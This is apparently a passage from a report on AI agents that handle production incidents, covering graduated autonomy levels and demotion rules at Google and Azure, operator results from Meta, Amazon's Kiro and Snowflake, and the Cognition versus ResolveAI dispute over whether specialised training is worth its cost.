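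A record built at level 2 can overstate how well an agent would perform on its own. If engineers reject one proposal in ten and the other nine all work, every executed repair succeeded, but the agent might have succeeded only nine times in ten without the engineers. The record therefore has to count rejected proposals as failures unless a reviewer finds that they would have worked.

At Google, an agent's authority can also shrink during an incident, because a high risk score lowers a level 3 request to level 2. Every tool an agent uses must offer a dry run, which predicts a command's effect without executing it. Engineers can also use an emergency control to pause all agents' actions or withdraw level 3 everywhere.

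*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar scheme for networks at Microsoft Azure. Malik's level 1, at which an agent acts after approval, corresponds to Google's level 2. Promotion requires good results over a minimum period on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, unnecessary actions, automatic rollbacks and human overrides. Demotion is automatic. An agent loses authority over a type of incident if its failures on that type pass a limit within a set period, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice only.

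The limit has to allow for bad luck. Suppose the rule demotes an agent after three failures in a group of 20 repairs. It would demote an agent that normally fails 5% of the time in about 8% of groups, and one whose failure rate had risen to 20% in about 79%. Lowering the limit to two failures would demote the second agent in 93% of groups, but it would also demote the first in 26%.

Changing the model or the reward, or adding a tool, makes a different agent. The new agent should repeat the earlier steps and start again at a lower level, even if the old one had earned level 3.

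### Reports from companies that run the agents

Meta's October 2026 report is the most useful late-2026 evidence from an operator, because it covers an agent Meta built for its own recommendation and ranking systems. The agent never executes a repair. Among teams whose experts had written diagnostic instructions for the agent, incidents handled with its help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Engineers' effort before mitigation was about 15% lower. Teams without custom instructions saw a reduction of only 0% to 10%.

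These comparisons are observational, so the interval accounts only for random variation. The contrast between the two kinds of team suggests that written expertise matters a great deal, but it could also arise because teams write instructions first for the faults they understand best.

Other operators report on tools or models that their own companies sell. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on Kiro, Amazon's coding service. In one case it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm, and the engineer only had to decide what to do. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Snowflake's agent investigates failures in the company's own data pipelines and proposes a code change in under 16 minutes on average, and a person decides whether to accept it.

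Malik reports the widest authority for an agent. The Azure system resolved over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, and under 5% of its actions were unnecessary. However, Malik is the sole author and doesn't give the number of incidents, and the 90% excludes unfamiliar faults, which are the hardest for an agent. Palcuie's evidence points the other way, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, still needed people on call in early 2026 to keep it running. This evidence carries some weight because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

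None of these reports isolates the effect of training an agent on an incident reward. Most describe general models with good tools and written guidance, which raises the question of whether the training is worthwhile.

### The dispute over specialised training

Rachleff and colleagues, at the coding company Cognition, list extra training for operations work among several techniques that "don't scale as models become more intelligent", along with very long prompts and custom software for analysing faults. Some of the group worked on specialised incident agents at an earlier company, TierZero. They argue that each technique makes up for a weakness in current models, so it stops helping and may get in the way when a stronger model arrives. They would put the effort into context, tools and a second agent that challenges the first one's conclusions.

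ResolveAI takes the opposite view, arguing that a model has to learn by practice which queries to make and in which order. Coding models learned from billions of published lines of code, but companies keep their incidents private, often never write down the cause, and delete the telemetry within weeks, so a larger general model has not seen this material either. ResolveAI offers its SRE-1 model as evidence.

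Both companies sell the product that their argument favours. Cognition's agent can run on any model, so the company gains when customers believe that general models are enough. SRE-1 is available only through ResolveAI. Snowflake praised SRE-1 in the announcement and sells the training service that ResolveAI used to build it. However, the sample configuration for Snowflake's own repair agent names a general model. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that NeuBird, a third vendor, also uses general models and focuses on mapping how a customer's services relate.

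Operators also disagree about whether to train the model. Google says that fine-tuning on its internal tools and common failures makes its models noticeably more accurate, but it gives no figures. Meta and the Kiro team don't train the model and instead store what they learn in files that engineers can review. In Meta's controlled test, adding its harness to the same Claude model, without any training, raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points and halved the time. The harness included stored knowledge of past incidents, so the result supports ResolveAI's point that general models lack something, but not its remedy.

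The two companies' headline results are compatible. SRE-1's improvement shows that training can help a 27-billion-parameter model on real incidents, but not that the same training would help a much stronger one. The Devin Oncall score shows that the newest general models can solve 17 injected faults. Another company's agent reached 100% with one of the same models, which suggests that the model mattered more than the software around it. An operator can't tell from either score how those models would do on ResolveAI's 49 hard cases.

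A test that could decide the matter would go as follows:

1. Collect incidents from companies whose data neither side has trained on, all more recent than the models.
2. Take a small model and a strong general one, and give each the same incident training. This makes four versions, two trained and two untrained.
3. Run all four with the same tools and the same written guidance, and set a limit on spending per incident.
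4. Have engineers grade the diagnoses without knowing which version wrote them, and check the repairs on a running system.
5. Repeat the test with the next generation of models.

If training added 30 points to the small model and 2 points to the strong one, Cognition would be right that training adds little ability. ResolveAI could still be right about price, which is a large part of its claim.

The price argument holds only if the advantage lasts long enough to recover the cost of training. SRE-1's final training run used at most about 91,000 processor-hours, or about $273,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, not counting earlier experiments or the 16 researchers. If the trained model saved 50 cents per investigation, it would recover that cost after about 546,000 investigations. That would take a vendor handling 5,000 alerts a day about 110 days. It would take a company with 20 incidents a week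 more than 500 years, so such a company has good reason to leave the training to others and spend its own time on the reward histories, the runbook and the trial.
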